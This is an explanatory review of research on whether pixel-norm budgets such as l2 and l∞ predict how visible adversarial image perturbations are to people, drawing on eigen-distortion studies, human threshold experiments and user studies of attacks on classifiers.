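$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta^{T}M\delta = \delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 - 1.8\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

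Raising both pixels by a gives 0.2a². Raising one by a and lowering the other by a gives 3.8a². The two changes have the same l2 norm, but the square root of the formula is more than four times as large for the second. The off-diagonal entries cause this difference because they multiply changes in different pixels, so their contribution depends on the signs and positions of those changes. The diagonal entries weight individual pixels. M also depends on x, so the same perturbation can be visible in the sky and invisible in grass.

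Quan and colleagues' measure fits this formula, with weights on the matrix's diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It can account for texture but still gives the uniform brightening and the random noise the same score.

The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it isn't reliable for a large edit such as the white square. It also gives δ and −δ the same score, although a faint light spot and a faint dark spot may not be equally visible.

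### The most and least visible distortions

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, found a way to test such models on people. Nobody can measure human sensitivity in every direction, and for a 224×224 colour image M would have about 23 billion entries. They therefore tested only the two directions in which a model predicts that people are most and least sensitive.

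These directions are eigenvectors of M, which are perturbations that M rescales without turning. If e is an eigenvector of length 1 and Me = λe, then eᵀMe = λ. The eigenvector with the largest λ is the distortion that the model predicts people will notice most easily for its l2 norm, and the one with the smallest λ is the distortion they should notice least. The predicted threshold, meaning the l2 norm at which a person can detect the distortion, is proportional to 1/√λ. The predicted ratio of the two thresholds is therefore

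$$\frac{T_{\text{least}}}{T_{\text{most}}} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

A computer can find the most visible distortion without storing M. It multiplies random noise by M, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats both steps on it until the pattern stops changing. A similar procedure with λ_max subtracted from the diagonal of M finds the least visible distortion.

Berardino and colleagues computed both distortions for six photographs and several models. In each trial, an observer saw the clean photograph and a distorted version for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. They ran 120 trials for each distortion, varying its strength. The threshold was the strength at which the observer chose correctly 75% of the time.

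If l2 measured visibility, all directions would have the same threshold and the ratio would be 1 for every model. A large measured ratio means that people are very sensitive to one of the directions found using the model and nearly blind to the other.

*Visibility of eigen-distortions of hierarchical models* (Berardino, Laparra and colleagues, 2017), an early report of the work, gives the measured ratios for one observer. It compares two neural networks with On-Off, a model that imitates the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station between the eye and the visual cortex. The researchers had fitted all three to people's ratings of distorted images. The last column shows the average base-2 logarithm converted to a ratio.

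| Model | Correlation with people's ratings | Mean log₂ of threshold ratio | Least visible ÷ most visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-Off | 0.83 | 8.57 | 380 |
| Network with batch normalisation | 0.86 | 3.68 | 13 |
| Network with local response normalisation | 0.86 | 2.19 | 4.6 |

In the same photograph, one On-Off distortion needed an l2 norm about 380 times as large as the other's before the observer could detect it. An l2 limit small enough to hide the more visible distortion would be hundreds of times too strict for the less visible one. No single l2 value can therefore separate visible changes from invisible ones, even for one person looking at one picture.

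The ratio of 380 comes from one observer, and the distortions were chosen to be extreme. Typical adversarial perturbations presumably fall between these extremes, and measuring their thresholds would require separate experiments. The full study used 19 observers to test the models fitted to ratings, and On-Off again did significantly better than the neural networks.

The full study also helps explain why. On-Off has 12 adjustable parameters, while the neural network it was compared with has 436,908. On-Off first compares each spot with its surroundings, then divides the result by the local brightness and again by the local contrast. These divisions reduce its response to a given change in bright or busy areas, roughly as light adaptation and masking do in people. Simpler versions that kept at least one division also predicted better than the networks, but removing both made the predictions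 worse.

Berardino and colleagues also used ten observers to test VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects. Its early layers predicted human sensitivity better than its later ones. The distortions that the later layers predicted would be least noticeable were generally easier for people to see than those predicted by the early layers.

These differences did not show up in the ratings in the table. All three models correlated with the ratings about equally well, the two networks slightly better than On-Off. So a measure can agree with people on a standard collection of distorted images and still be badly wrong about a perturbation made to exploit its errors, which is the kind an attacker would look for.

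Feather and colleagues extended the method to compare several models at once. For a given image, they search for the two distortions for which the models' predictions of relative visibility differ most. They tested On-Off and its three simpler versions, scaling each pair of distortions so that one model predicted they would be equally visible. For two of the models, one distortion was obvious and the other invisible, so those models were clearly wrong. On-Off and the simplest version both passed, although the simplest had done worst of the four in the threshold experiment. This is weaker evidence, because Feather and colleagues judged these images by eye and did not measure thresholds. They also tried two random distortions, but the four models predicted nearly the same relative visibility for those, so random noise is a poor way to find out which measure of visibility is right.

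### Recent work on how p shapes a perturbation

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) studied how the choice of norm affects the form of an attack. They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on nine networks and four image datasets. To compare the shapes of equally effective perturbations, they set a separate budget for each p so that every attack reduced accuracy to a third of its normal level.

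Duhme and colleagues measured sparsity, the extent to which a few values account for most of the change, with two formulas. One, the Hoyer measure, is based on the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm and ranges from 0 to 1. In the worked example it is 0 for both the brightening and the noise, and 0.97 for the white square. To measure smoothness, they blurred the perturbation and recorded how much it changed, filtered out its fine detail, and checked how well each pixel matched a straight-line estimate from its neighbours. Unlike the norms, these smoothness measures depend on the position and sign of the changes. For example, blurring leaves a uniform brightening unchanged but removes most random noise.

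Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity peaked near 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise was a p between 1.3 and 1.5, rather than the usual 1 or 2. The best value was about 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually higher for transformers.

The results near p = 1 are less certain. Duhme and colleagues had to use one algorithm at p = 1 and another for larger p, and they attribute the unexpected drop in sparsity below p = 1.3 mainly to this switch. They also contradict themselves about which algorithm gives sparser perturbations.

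An l1 budget favours concentrated changes, as the white square's low l1 norm suggests. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept p at 1 but also capped the change to any single value, so that the attack had to spread out. Without the cap, their ImageNet budget of 20 would let an attacker turn 20 values from black to white. With a cap of 4/255, for example, an attack must change at least 1,275 values to use the whole budget.

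For each of 18 combinations of attack, standard model and image collection, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. A cap of 32/255 or less was enough every time. At the chosen caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, the largest change to any value fell by 80%, and the number of values that effectively carried the perturbation nearly tripled. (The 97% partly reflects the 95% rule.)

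The attack had to stay under the cap while it searched. One attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 92% of the time when it did so, but only 4% of the time when Shirian and colleagues clipped the finished perturbation instead. Results on adversarially trained models were mixed. One attack on models trained against l∞ perturbations kept less than 95% of its success under every cap.

Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped perturbations with the same l1 norm to check that the capped attacks weren't just making smaller changes. On ImageNet, capping reduced the typical largest change from 117 levels to 4 and raised the effective number of changed values from 215 to 1,770. This effective number is the squared l1 norm divided by the squared l2 norm, so with the l1 norm fixed, the l2 norm must have fallen by a factor of roughly three. Two perturbations with equal l1 norms can therefore differ considerably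 in l2, just as two with equal l2 norms can differ in l∞.

In a separate ImageNet comparison, the capped attacks also had lower LPIPS and DISTS, a similar learned distance. With the cap, one attack's median LPIPS was 68% lower and its median DISTS was 62% lower. Shirian and colleagues say these results do not show that people can't see the perturbations. Neither 2026 study tested human observers, so we don't know whether a p of 1.4 or a cap on each value makes an attack harder to see.

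## How well do the norms predict what people notice?

Two experiments from 2019 compared the norms with people's responses to adversarial perturbations. In one, ordering 360 altered images by l2 norm gave almost the same ranking as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.958. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.) In the other, the same photograph was changed in two different ways, and the l2 norm at which people began to notice the change was four times as large for one as for the other. The results are compatible, because comparing weak and strong noise is much easier than comparing noise with another kind of change.

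### Grading the damage side by side

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) applied six attacks, each at five strengths, to twelve ImageNet photographs cropped to 299×299 pixels, to make 360 adversarial images. The attacks targeted Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They included the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the classifier's prediction changes.

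Eighteen observers viewed the images in a laboratory with controlled lighting, sitting about seven picture heights from the screen. They knew that the source image was always on the left and the adversarial one on the right. They graded the damage on the usual five-point scale. Fezza and colleagues then checked how closely the norms and fifteen established measures of image fidelity followed the average grades. The table shows some of the results. The linear correlations were calculated after fitting a curve to each measure's scores.

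| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| l2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| VSI (visual saliency-based index) | 0.955 | 0.876 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| l0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| UQI (universal quality index) | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| l∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues concluded that the lp norms are "non-suitable" for measuring the visible size of adversarial perturbations, and recommended the fidelity measures instead. Their results support this for l∞, which came last on every test, but not for l2, which Fezza and colleagues themselves called acceptable. Only MAD ranked the images better than l2, and l2's linear correlation was near the middle of the fifteen alternatives.

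One of those alternatives is also the l2 norm in another form. PSNR, a standard measure in image compression, is defined from the mean squared error. For a perturbation δ on the 0–255 scale, it equals

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\left(255\sqrt{n}\right) - 20\log_{10}\|\delta\|_2$$

Every image in the experiment had the same number of values n, so PSNR and l2 must rank the images in the same order, with a higher PSNR corresponding to a lower l2. This is why both have a rank correlation of 0.958. PSNR's higher linear correlation comes only from its logarithm, which made its scores easier to fit with the chosen curve, and not from a better model of human vision.

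The l∞ norm probably did badly because the six attacks spread their changes differently. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every value by the same amount, while Carlini and Wagner's attack can change a few values a lot and most of them very little. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) gives rough figures for a similar pair of attacks. The researchers judged by eye that a fast gradient sign perturbation became visible at an l∞ norm of about 15 levels, and that one from a minimum-norm attack like the one Szegedy and colleagues used became visible at about 100. The average absolute change per pixel was about 15 levels at both thresholds, so it matched visibility better than l∞ did for these two attacks.

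### Raising a perturbation until it shows

Sen and colleagues compared the thresholds at which people notice a change, as Berardino and colleagues did with eigen-distortions. If a norm measures visibility correctly, all just-noticeable versions of a photograph should be the same distance from the original in that norm, however the photograph was changed. This test doesn't require guessing the right perturbation budget in advance.

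Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks, in which a photograph suddenly became very noisy. In the other trials, participants started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation to it step by step. They could return to the original at any time, and submitted the image when it first looked different.

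Each photograph had ten perturbations. Two came from the fast gradient sign method and PGD. The other eight changed a chosen set of values by equal amounts: a single red value, 288 values, a central square of 101×101 pixels, or the whole picture. Values below 128 went up and the rest went down, so changing the whole picture faded it towards mid-grey.

The table gives some of the median thresholds. The l2 norms for the cat and the panda follow from the number of values and the size of the change to each. The "levels" figure for PGD is a root mean square, because PGD doesn't change every value equally.

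| Photograph | Change | Values changed | Levels at threshold | l2 norm at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw | Whole picture | 268,203 | 8.5 | 4,402 |
| Macaw | PGD | up to 268,203 | 2.0 | 1,049 |
| Cat | Red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 62 | 1,052 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 | 628 |
| Cat | 8×12 rectangle | 288 | 35 | 594 |
| Cat | 101×101 square | 30,603 | 12 | 2,099 |
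| Panda | Red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 | 976 |
| Panda | All three colours of scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 526 |
| Panda | 101×101 square | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 |
| Panda | Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 |

In the macaw image, people noticed the PGD perturbation at an l2 norm of about 1,049 but didn't notice the fading until 4,402. Any l2 budget between those values would allow a PGD perturbation that most participants could see but exclude a fading that most could not.

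This rules out l2, and two comparisons count against every other value of p as well. Changing k values by the same amount a gives an lp norm of a·k^(1/p), so every lp norm predicts the same threshold a for two perturbations that change the same number of values. Each comparison used two perturbations that changed 288 values, and their thresholds differed. On the cat, the median threshold was 37 levels for red values around the eyes and 62 for red values scattered over the picture, presumably because people look at the eyes first. On the panda, changing all three colours of 96 scattered pixels became noticeable at 31 levels, while changing only the red of 288 pixels took 57.5.

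In the panda picture, people noticed fading of the central square at 6 levels, but fading of the whole picture only at 9.5. No lp norm can explain this, because fading the whole picture includes fading the square, so at equal strength it has the larger norm for every finite p and the same l∞ norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black and white fur.

### Why the 3-norm did best

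Sen and colleagues also looked for the measure that best approximates human perception. They divided each measure's distances by its distance from the source image to a black image, then compared how much the results varied across the just-noticeable images. The l3 distances varied least.

The cat's rectangle and square suggest why. The square has 106 times as many values as the rectangle, whose threshold was 35 levels. If l2 were right, the square's threshold would be lower by a factor of √106, or about 10, at 3.4 levels. If l∞ were right, it would also be 35. The l3 norm gives 7.4, and the measured threshold was 12. People notice fainter changes when the changes cover a larger area, but the effect is weaker than l2 implies, and l∞ doesn't account for it.

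Sen and colleagues' scaling affects the spread, because a measure that gives every perturbation a tiny distance compared with a black image's gets a low spread almost automatically. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues later summarized the same experiment more cleanly. For each measure and photograph, they divided the largest median distance at threshold by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1.

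| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 73,853 | 49,559 | 46,460 |
| l2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| l3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| l∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features, l2 | 512 | 683 | 381 |

(The paper prints 499,559 for the macaw's l1 ratio. The thresholds give 49,559, so this looks like a misprint.)

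The l3 norm did best on two photographs and l∞ on the panda. The alternatives to the pixel norms did far worse. Earth mover's distance, as Sen and colleagues used it, is the least total change needed to turn one image's collection of pixel values into the other's. It doesn't depend on where the pixels are, and its ratios are close to those of l1. On the macaw, the distance between network features had a median of 1.8 at the threshold for scattered red values and 13.6 at the threshold for PGD. This was a hard test for the feature distance, because the features came from Inception v3, the same network that PGD had attacked, and a perturbation designed to change a network's output will move its internal features a long way.

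The ratios for l1, l2 and l3 all compare the whole-picture change with the change to a single value. That comparison is unreliable because in about half of the single-value trials, the participant saw no difference even at 128 levels and gave up. The table leaves those trials out, which makes a single value look easier to notice than it was. If the true threshold was at least 129 levels, as seems likely from these failures, the ratio between the two changes would be no more than about 44 in l2 and 5.5 in l3. Leaving out the failures therefore makes l2 and l3 look worse than they are. It probably also makes l∞ look better than it is, because a change to a single value has a large l∞ norm by the time people notice it. In a second table, which counts the failures but uses the first quartile instead of the median, l3 again ranks first for the macaw and the cat, and l∞ ranks first for the panda.

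The thresholds for equal numbers of values rule out every lp norm, including l3, and Sen and colleagues don't claim that l3 is correct.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Fezza and colleagues attacked one network using only gradient-based methods, most of which produce something like fine noise. They varied the attack strength to cover every grade from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". Their settings for the fast gradient sign method ran from 0.002 to 0.4, a factor of 200. For one iterative attack they ran from 0.003 to 3, which is more than the full range from black to white on a 0–1 scale. Nearly any measure that grows with the amount of noise will sort such images fairly well. Even l0, which ignores how much each value changes, reached a rank correlation of 0.915.

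The correlation between l2 and visibility depends on how wide a range of norms an experiment covers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the l2 norms are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a factor of 200, and the visible strength of each perturbation differs from what its norm predicts by a random factor, typically about 1.6 either way. The correlation between the logarithms of the norm and the visible strength is then about 0.96, close to what Fezza and colleagues found. If the norms covered only a factor of two and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would be about 0.40. The narrow range is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to know which of two similar attacks is less visible.

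Sen and colleagues instead held visibility constant at the threshold, so differences in strength could not make the norms agree with what people notice. They chose ten patterns that differ in area, position and colour. Their results are strong evidence against l2 as a general measure of visibility. But eight of the patterns don't look like the output of an ordinary attack, so the results don't show how poorly l2 compares the visibility of two noise-like attacks.

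The tasks also differed. Most of the laboratory grades were for plainly visible damage, whereas the threshold experiment measured the point at which a change becomes visible. A measure can rank "slightly annoying" and "very annoying" images correctly and still misplace that point. A change may also be easier to notice when people step through versions of a photograph in the same position than when they compare two pictures side by side. The online participants chose their own screens and viewing distances, which affect how well people can see fine noise.

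Neither experiment used many photographs. The twelve in the laboratory varied in colour and detail, and l2 did well even though Fezza and colleagues pooled them all. The three in the threshold experiment are enough to refute a rule that is supposed to hold for every image, but not to estimate how large its errors usually are. (The categorisation study by Sharif and colleagues can't settle the matter, because people can notice a change long before they would give the image a new label.)

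The evidence so far fits the view that l2 works well for ranking strengths of one noise-like kind of perturbation, but poorly for comparing different kinds. A direct test would include several kinds at overlapping strengths in one experiment, as Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi did in 2021 when they compared learned measures with the norms.

### People inside the attack

If a norm is a poor stand-in for human judgment, an attacker could ask people instead. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) built such an attack in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*. It uses an evolutionary search, which generates a batch of random perturbations, keeps the best few, and generates the next batch from a distribution shifted towards them. The search requires only a choice of the best candidates, so a person can make that choice without scoring the images. In each round, the program blacks out every image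 that the classifier still gives the same label as the source image, and the person picks the remaining images that look closest to the source.

Salamati and colleagues first checked whether people agree on what looks closest. They took ten source images of traffic signs and everyday objects, ran the search for three rounds, and showed the misclassified candidates, up to 20 per source, to 20 students and researchers. Each participant picked five. On average, a participant's selection differed from the group's average selection by 0.73 of a choice, compared with 1.18 for a selection based on the l1 norm.

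Salamati and colleagues cite this as evidence that the norm's ranking departs from human perception. It does, but the departure is easy to overstate. Picking five of 20 images at random would give a difference of 3.75 on average. If most of the 20 candidates were on display, the l1 norm agreed with people far better than chance, though not as well as people agreed with one another. All the candidates for a source came from a single search, so this is another case where a norm predicts perception fairly well when the changes are all of one kind. The experiment didn't include l2.

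They also attacked digit classifiers trained to resist l∞ perturbations. With a training budget of 0.1, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 10% of images, and the search involving a person succeeded on 73.3%. The comparison is uneven because the fast gradient sign method had to stay within the budget and the search did not. The search also counted any misclassified digit that people could still read as a success, even if the change was visible.

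### Recent studies with a fixed l∞ budget

More recent studies have tested budgets that researchers commonly use. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each viewed 50 bird images, one at a time, and said whether each had been perturbed. The images were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and attacked with l∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. People did poorly on the weakest perturbations, but a majority recognised the attacked images at 4 levels, and more than 80% did at 8 levels, the usual CIFAR-10 budget. For this one kind of attack on bird photographs, a larger l∞ budget made the perturbation more visible.

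People can notice perturbations with the same budget at very different rates in different studies. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested their own attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They showed people 25 photographs altered by the attack and 25 unaltered ones in random order. People identified only 27.4% of the altered images at 8 levels and 42% at 16 levels. Even the rate at 16 levels was about half the rate for the bird perturbations at 8.

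The instructions may explain part of that gap. The bird survey began with examples of perturbed and unperturbed images, and its participants saw the same photographs repeatedly at different strengths, which probably helped them. Zhao and colleagues' participants seem to have been more reluctant to call an image perturbed. They wrongly flagged 2% of the unaltered images in the 16-level test and 6.9% in the 8-level test. Across altered and unaltered images, they were right 70% of the time at 16 levels and 60% at 8, compared with 50% for guessing, so they could detect the perturbations, but not reliably.

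Zhao and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem by comparing four attacks in a single task. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, all with a budget of 16 levels. Every image was perturbed, but the participants were told that exactly half were, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The l2 figures in the table are averages from the main experiments. They are given per value on the 0–1 scale, where a budget of 16 levels allows at most 0.063.

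| Attack | l2 per value | Share of images picked |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.057 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.060 | 54% |
| M-Attack | 0.036 | 30% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.044 | 32% |

These percentages are relative because participants had to pick half the images, so the four attacks' shares must average 50%. They show that an equal l∞ budget doesn't make attacks equally visible, but they don't measure how many perturbations people would detect unprompted.

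The l2 norm does somewhat better here, since people picked the two attacks with larger l2 norms more often than the other two. But people picked SSA-CWA much less often than AnyAttack, even though its l2 norm is slightly larger. M-Attack-V2's l2 norm is 22% larger than M-Attack's, but people picked the two almost equally often. With ten participants, a gap of two percentage points means little, but the 30-point gap between AnyAttack and SSA-CWA is hard to dismiss as chance.

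The simple account therefore needs to be narrower. All four attacks add a limited change to every part of the picture, so they are much more alike than a PGD perturbation and a uniform fading, yet l2 still doesn't rank them correctly by visibility. Norms are most reliable for comparing different strengths of the same attack. Between attacks, only a large difference in l2 is informative.

Two other studies found large effects of the image and the form of the perturbation. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and perturbed high-resolution photographs of faces side by side, 30 pairs for each budget. At a budget of 4 levels they did no better than chance, although a majority of people in the bird survey could spot perturbations of that size without the original beside them. *IAP* (2025) tested adversarial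 patches, perturbations confined to a small part of the image. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, detected 94.5% of the patches from one method but only 4.2% from another that chooses where to put the patch and how to shape it so that it is hard to see. That study didn't match the patches by norm, so it doesn't show how much of the difference a norm would have predicted.

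Small user studies are better at showing that people notice a perturbation than at showing that they don't. If ten people fail to tell altered images from clean ones, the sample may be too small to reveal a difference. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, address this by setting a tolerance in advance. Participants rate how modified each image looks, and an attack passes only if the average rating of its images is within 0.2 of the average for real photographs. They screened participants for colour blindness and inattention and collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people. They tested six attacks that have no pixel-norm limit, three that alter colours and three that use image generators, and all six failed.

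Fazlija and colleagues say attacks without a norm limit need human testing because they lack the "norm-based guarantees of imperceptibility" that limited attacks have. The bird survey suggests that limited attacks need human testing too, since a budget of 8 levels did not guarantee that changes would be imperceptible.

### The source image matters too

People's thresholds for noticing a change depend on the photograph, although a norm budget is supposed to mean the same thing for every photograph. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, the median participant noticed the central square at 6 levels on the panda and at 12 on the cat. Sen and colleagues changed the same pixels in the same way in both photographs, except for the direction of each change.

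The norm needed to fool a classifier also varies with the source image. Ozbulak and colleagues generated 825,005 adversarial images from 19,025 ImageNet photographs, each of which fooled at least one network other than the one used to make it. The average perturbation could differ by up to 1.01 in l2 and 8 levels in l∞ depending on which 1,000 photographs a researcher drew. For about half of the photographs, ordinary noise or a change of contrast, within a limit of 38 levels, could change at least one network's classification. Two papers that report different average norms may therefore have used equally strong attacks on different photographs.

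An attack goes unnoticed only if it fools the classifier with a smaller change than a viewer would notice. Sen, Zhu and colleagues give one example above the usual 8-level budget and one below it. Inception v3 relabelled the cat as a lynx once the 8×12 rectangle had changed by 20 levels, but people didn't notice the rectangle until it had changed by 35. A defender who considers only perturbations of up to 8 levels would not test for this attack. People noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation on the panda at 4 levels, so the same budget also includes attacks that a human inspector would probably catch.

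## Can an image at a small norm look unlike its source?

A perturbed image can look unlike its source because it has visible noise or because its content has changed. Visible noise makes a photograph of a dog look grainy and gives away an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but the label "dog" stays correct. If the perturbation turns the dog into a cat or leaves an empty lawn, the label is wrong, and a researcher who still scores the classifier against it will count correct answers as errors.

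### Noise on smooth backgrounds

A minimum-norm attack keeps the total change small but doesn't steer it towards places where people can't see it. It makes the largest changes to the pixel values that most affect the classifier's scores, even in plain areas such as sky, where no texture hides the changes.

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows examples where Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack left visible noise on the plain backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. Luo and Lin's attack splits each image into a coarse version and fine detail, and penalises changes to the coarse version, which moves the perturbation to edges and textures. On ImageNet, the largest change to any value in an image averaged about 0.04 (10 levels) for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.01 for Luo and Lin's.

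The comparison probably overstates the noise that a true minimum-norm attack would add. Luo and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with a confidence setting of 40, so it had to raise the wrong label's score well above the correct label's, not just change the answer. They also judged visibility by eye and by formula, and did not test it on observers.

If an attack on a standard model stops as soon as the answer changes, the perturbation is often too small to see. The perturbation that changed the model's answer for the retriever to "microwave" had an l2 norm of 0.7 on the 0–1 scale. In the threshold experiment by Sen and colleagues, the median participant noticed a PGD perturbation of the macaw at an l2 norm of 4.1 (1,049 on the 0–255 scale), about six times as large. Both images are 299×299, but the photographs and attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, though the gap is wide.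 In the bird survey from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, people were also poor at spotting perturbations of one level.

Similarity formulas provide weaker evidence. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* calls perturbations of at most 2/255 imperceptible because they have a PSNR above 40 dB and an SSIM above 0.985, thresholds taken from an earlier study. But any perturbation of at most 2/255 has a PSNR of at least 20·log₁₀(255/2), or about 42 dB, so it passes the PSNR threshold however visible it is.

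The smallest perturbation that fools a classifier is more likely to be visible as noise when the classifier is hard to fool, because that perturbation has a larger norm.

### Images made to mislead people

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a perturbation within a norm limit can make people mislabel an image. They recruited 399 people in the United States through Prolific. Separate groups labelled the unaltered source images, adversarial images made to fool only a classifier, and images made to fool both the classifier and people. The classifiers were the adversarially trained models of Mądry and colleagues.

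In the l0 norm experiment, 201 people labelled digits. An automatic attack fooled the classifier on 68 of 75 digits and changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. A member of the team then edited the same 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, checking the classifier's output while editing, and changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35.

For l2 and l∞, 99 people each labelled CIFAR-10 images made from 100 sources. The l2 attack started from an image at a distance of exactly 6 from the source and kept that distance while it searched for a classifier error. The starting image had a high SSIM with the source for the ordinary adversarial images and a low SSIM for the misleading ones. The l∞ attack was PGD with a limit of 0.1, and after each step the researchers raised SSIM for the ordinary images or lowered it for the misleading ones.

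The table shows how often people chose the correct label of the source image.

| Norm | Size of change | Source images | Ordinary adversarial images | Images made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, digits | 4.5–4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the hand-edited digits, a few strokes clearly changed the content by turning one digit into another. People who saw them chose the wrong digit and were almost as confident (4.19 on a five-point scale) as people who saw the unaltered digits (4.47).

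An automatic attack can change more pixels than these hand edits did and leave the digit readable. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports that 349 participants correctly labelled 90% of altered digits when the distortion was below 14.29%, and 71% when it was above. The hand edits changed less than a third as many pixels as that threshold allows, but in places where the changes would turn one digit into another.

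For l2 and l∞, average confidence on the misleading images fell to about 3, so many participants weren't sure what they saw. Lowering SSIM damages the local pattern that makes an object recognisable, but the method doesn't draw a new object, so these images probably lost their old content without gaining any. They still show that l2 distance doesn't separate readable images from badly damaged ones, since both sets were exactly 6 from their sources by that measure.

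### Were the budgets too large?

One objection is that Sharif and colleagues used much larger budgets than are usual today. The usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, a twelfth of the distance they used. Their l∞ limit of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, more than three times the usual 8. Changing every value by 8 levels, the most the usual l∞ budget allows, gives an l2 norm of only 1.74, so none of their l2 images would fit within that budget either.

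Sharif and colleagues took their l∞ limit from earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues. They found no published l2 limit for changes people can't see, so they chose 6 by trial. They defended this choice by noting that accuracy on ordinary adversarial images was 89%, not significantly below the 93% on the sources. They concede that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people, but add that lower limits might also stop attacks from working. This reply is convincing only for adversarially trained models, since the standard model on RobustBench already scores 0% at an l2 budget of 0.5.

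The objection therefore succeeds against the l2 and l∞ results, which provide little evidence about current benchmarks. It doesn't affect the l0 result, because the hand edits changed slightly fewer pixels than an ordinary attack did. Sharif and colleagues also warn against taking their study as evidence that earlier adversarial images looked different from their sources. A norm limit may allow a misleading image that no ordinary attack would produce.

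### Removing a tennis ball

The same problem arises in photographs. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, altered an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball" in two ways. One change removed the ball and had an l2 norm of 23.2. The other, which they judged nearly imperceptible, had an l2 norm of 24.3. An l2 budget large enough to allow the nearly imperceptible change therefore also allows the removal of the ball.

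A short calculation shows why removing an object can have such a small norm. Suppose the object fills a share s of a picture with n values, and replacing it changes those values by a typical amount a. The l2 norm is then a√(sn). Noise of typical size b over the whole picture has a norm of b√n, so the two are equal when

$$b = a\sqrt{s}$$

If the photograph is 224×224 and a is 0.4, a norm of 23.2 is enough to replace 2.2% of the picture, a square about 33 pixels wide. Noise with the same norm, spread over the whole picture, changes each value by 15 levels. Removing a smaller object produces a smaller norm, so the matching noise is weaker. It is about 3 levels for an object that fills 0.1% of the picture.

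The example has two weaknesses. The photograph also contains a strawberry, so its label was already ambiguous, as Jacobsen and colleagues note. And an l2 norm of 24.3, spread evenly over a 224×224 image, changes each value by 16 levels, which people would normally notice. But the argument holds even if the change is visible, as long as the tennis ball stays recognisable.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives two further examples. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and one with a norm of 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. In both cases, the animal is still visible when random noise of the same norm is added instead.

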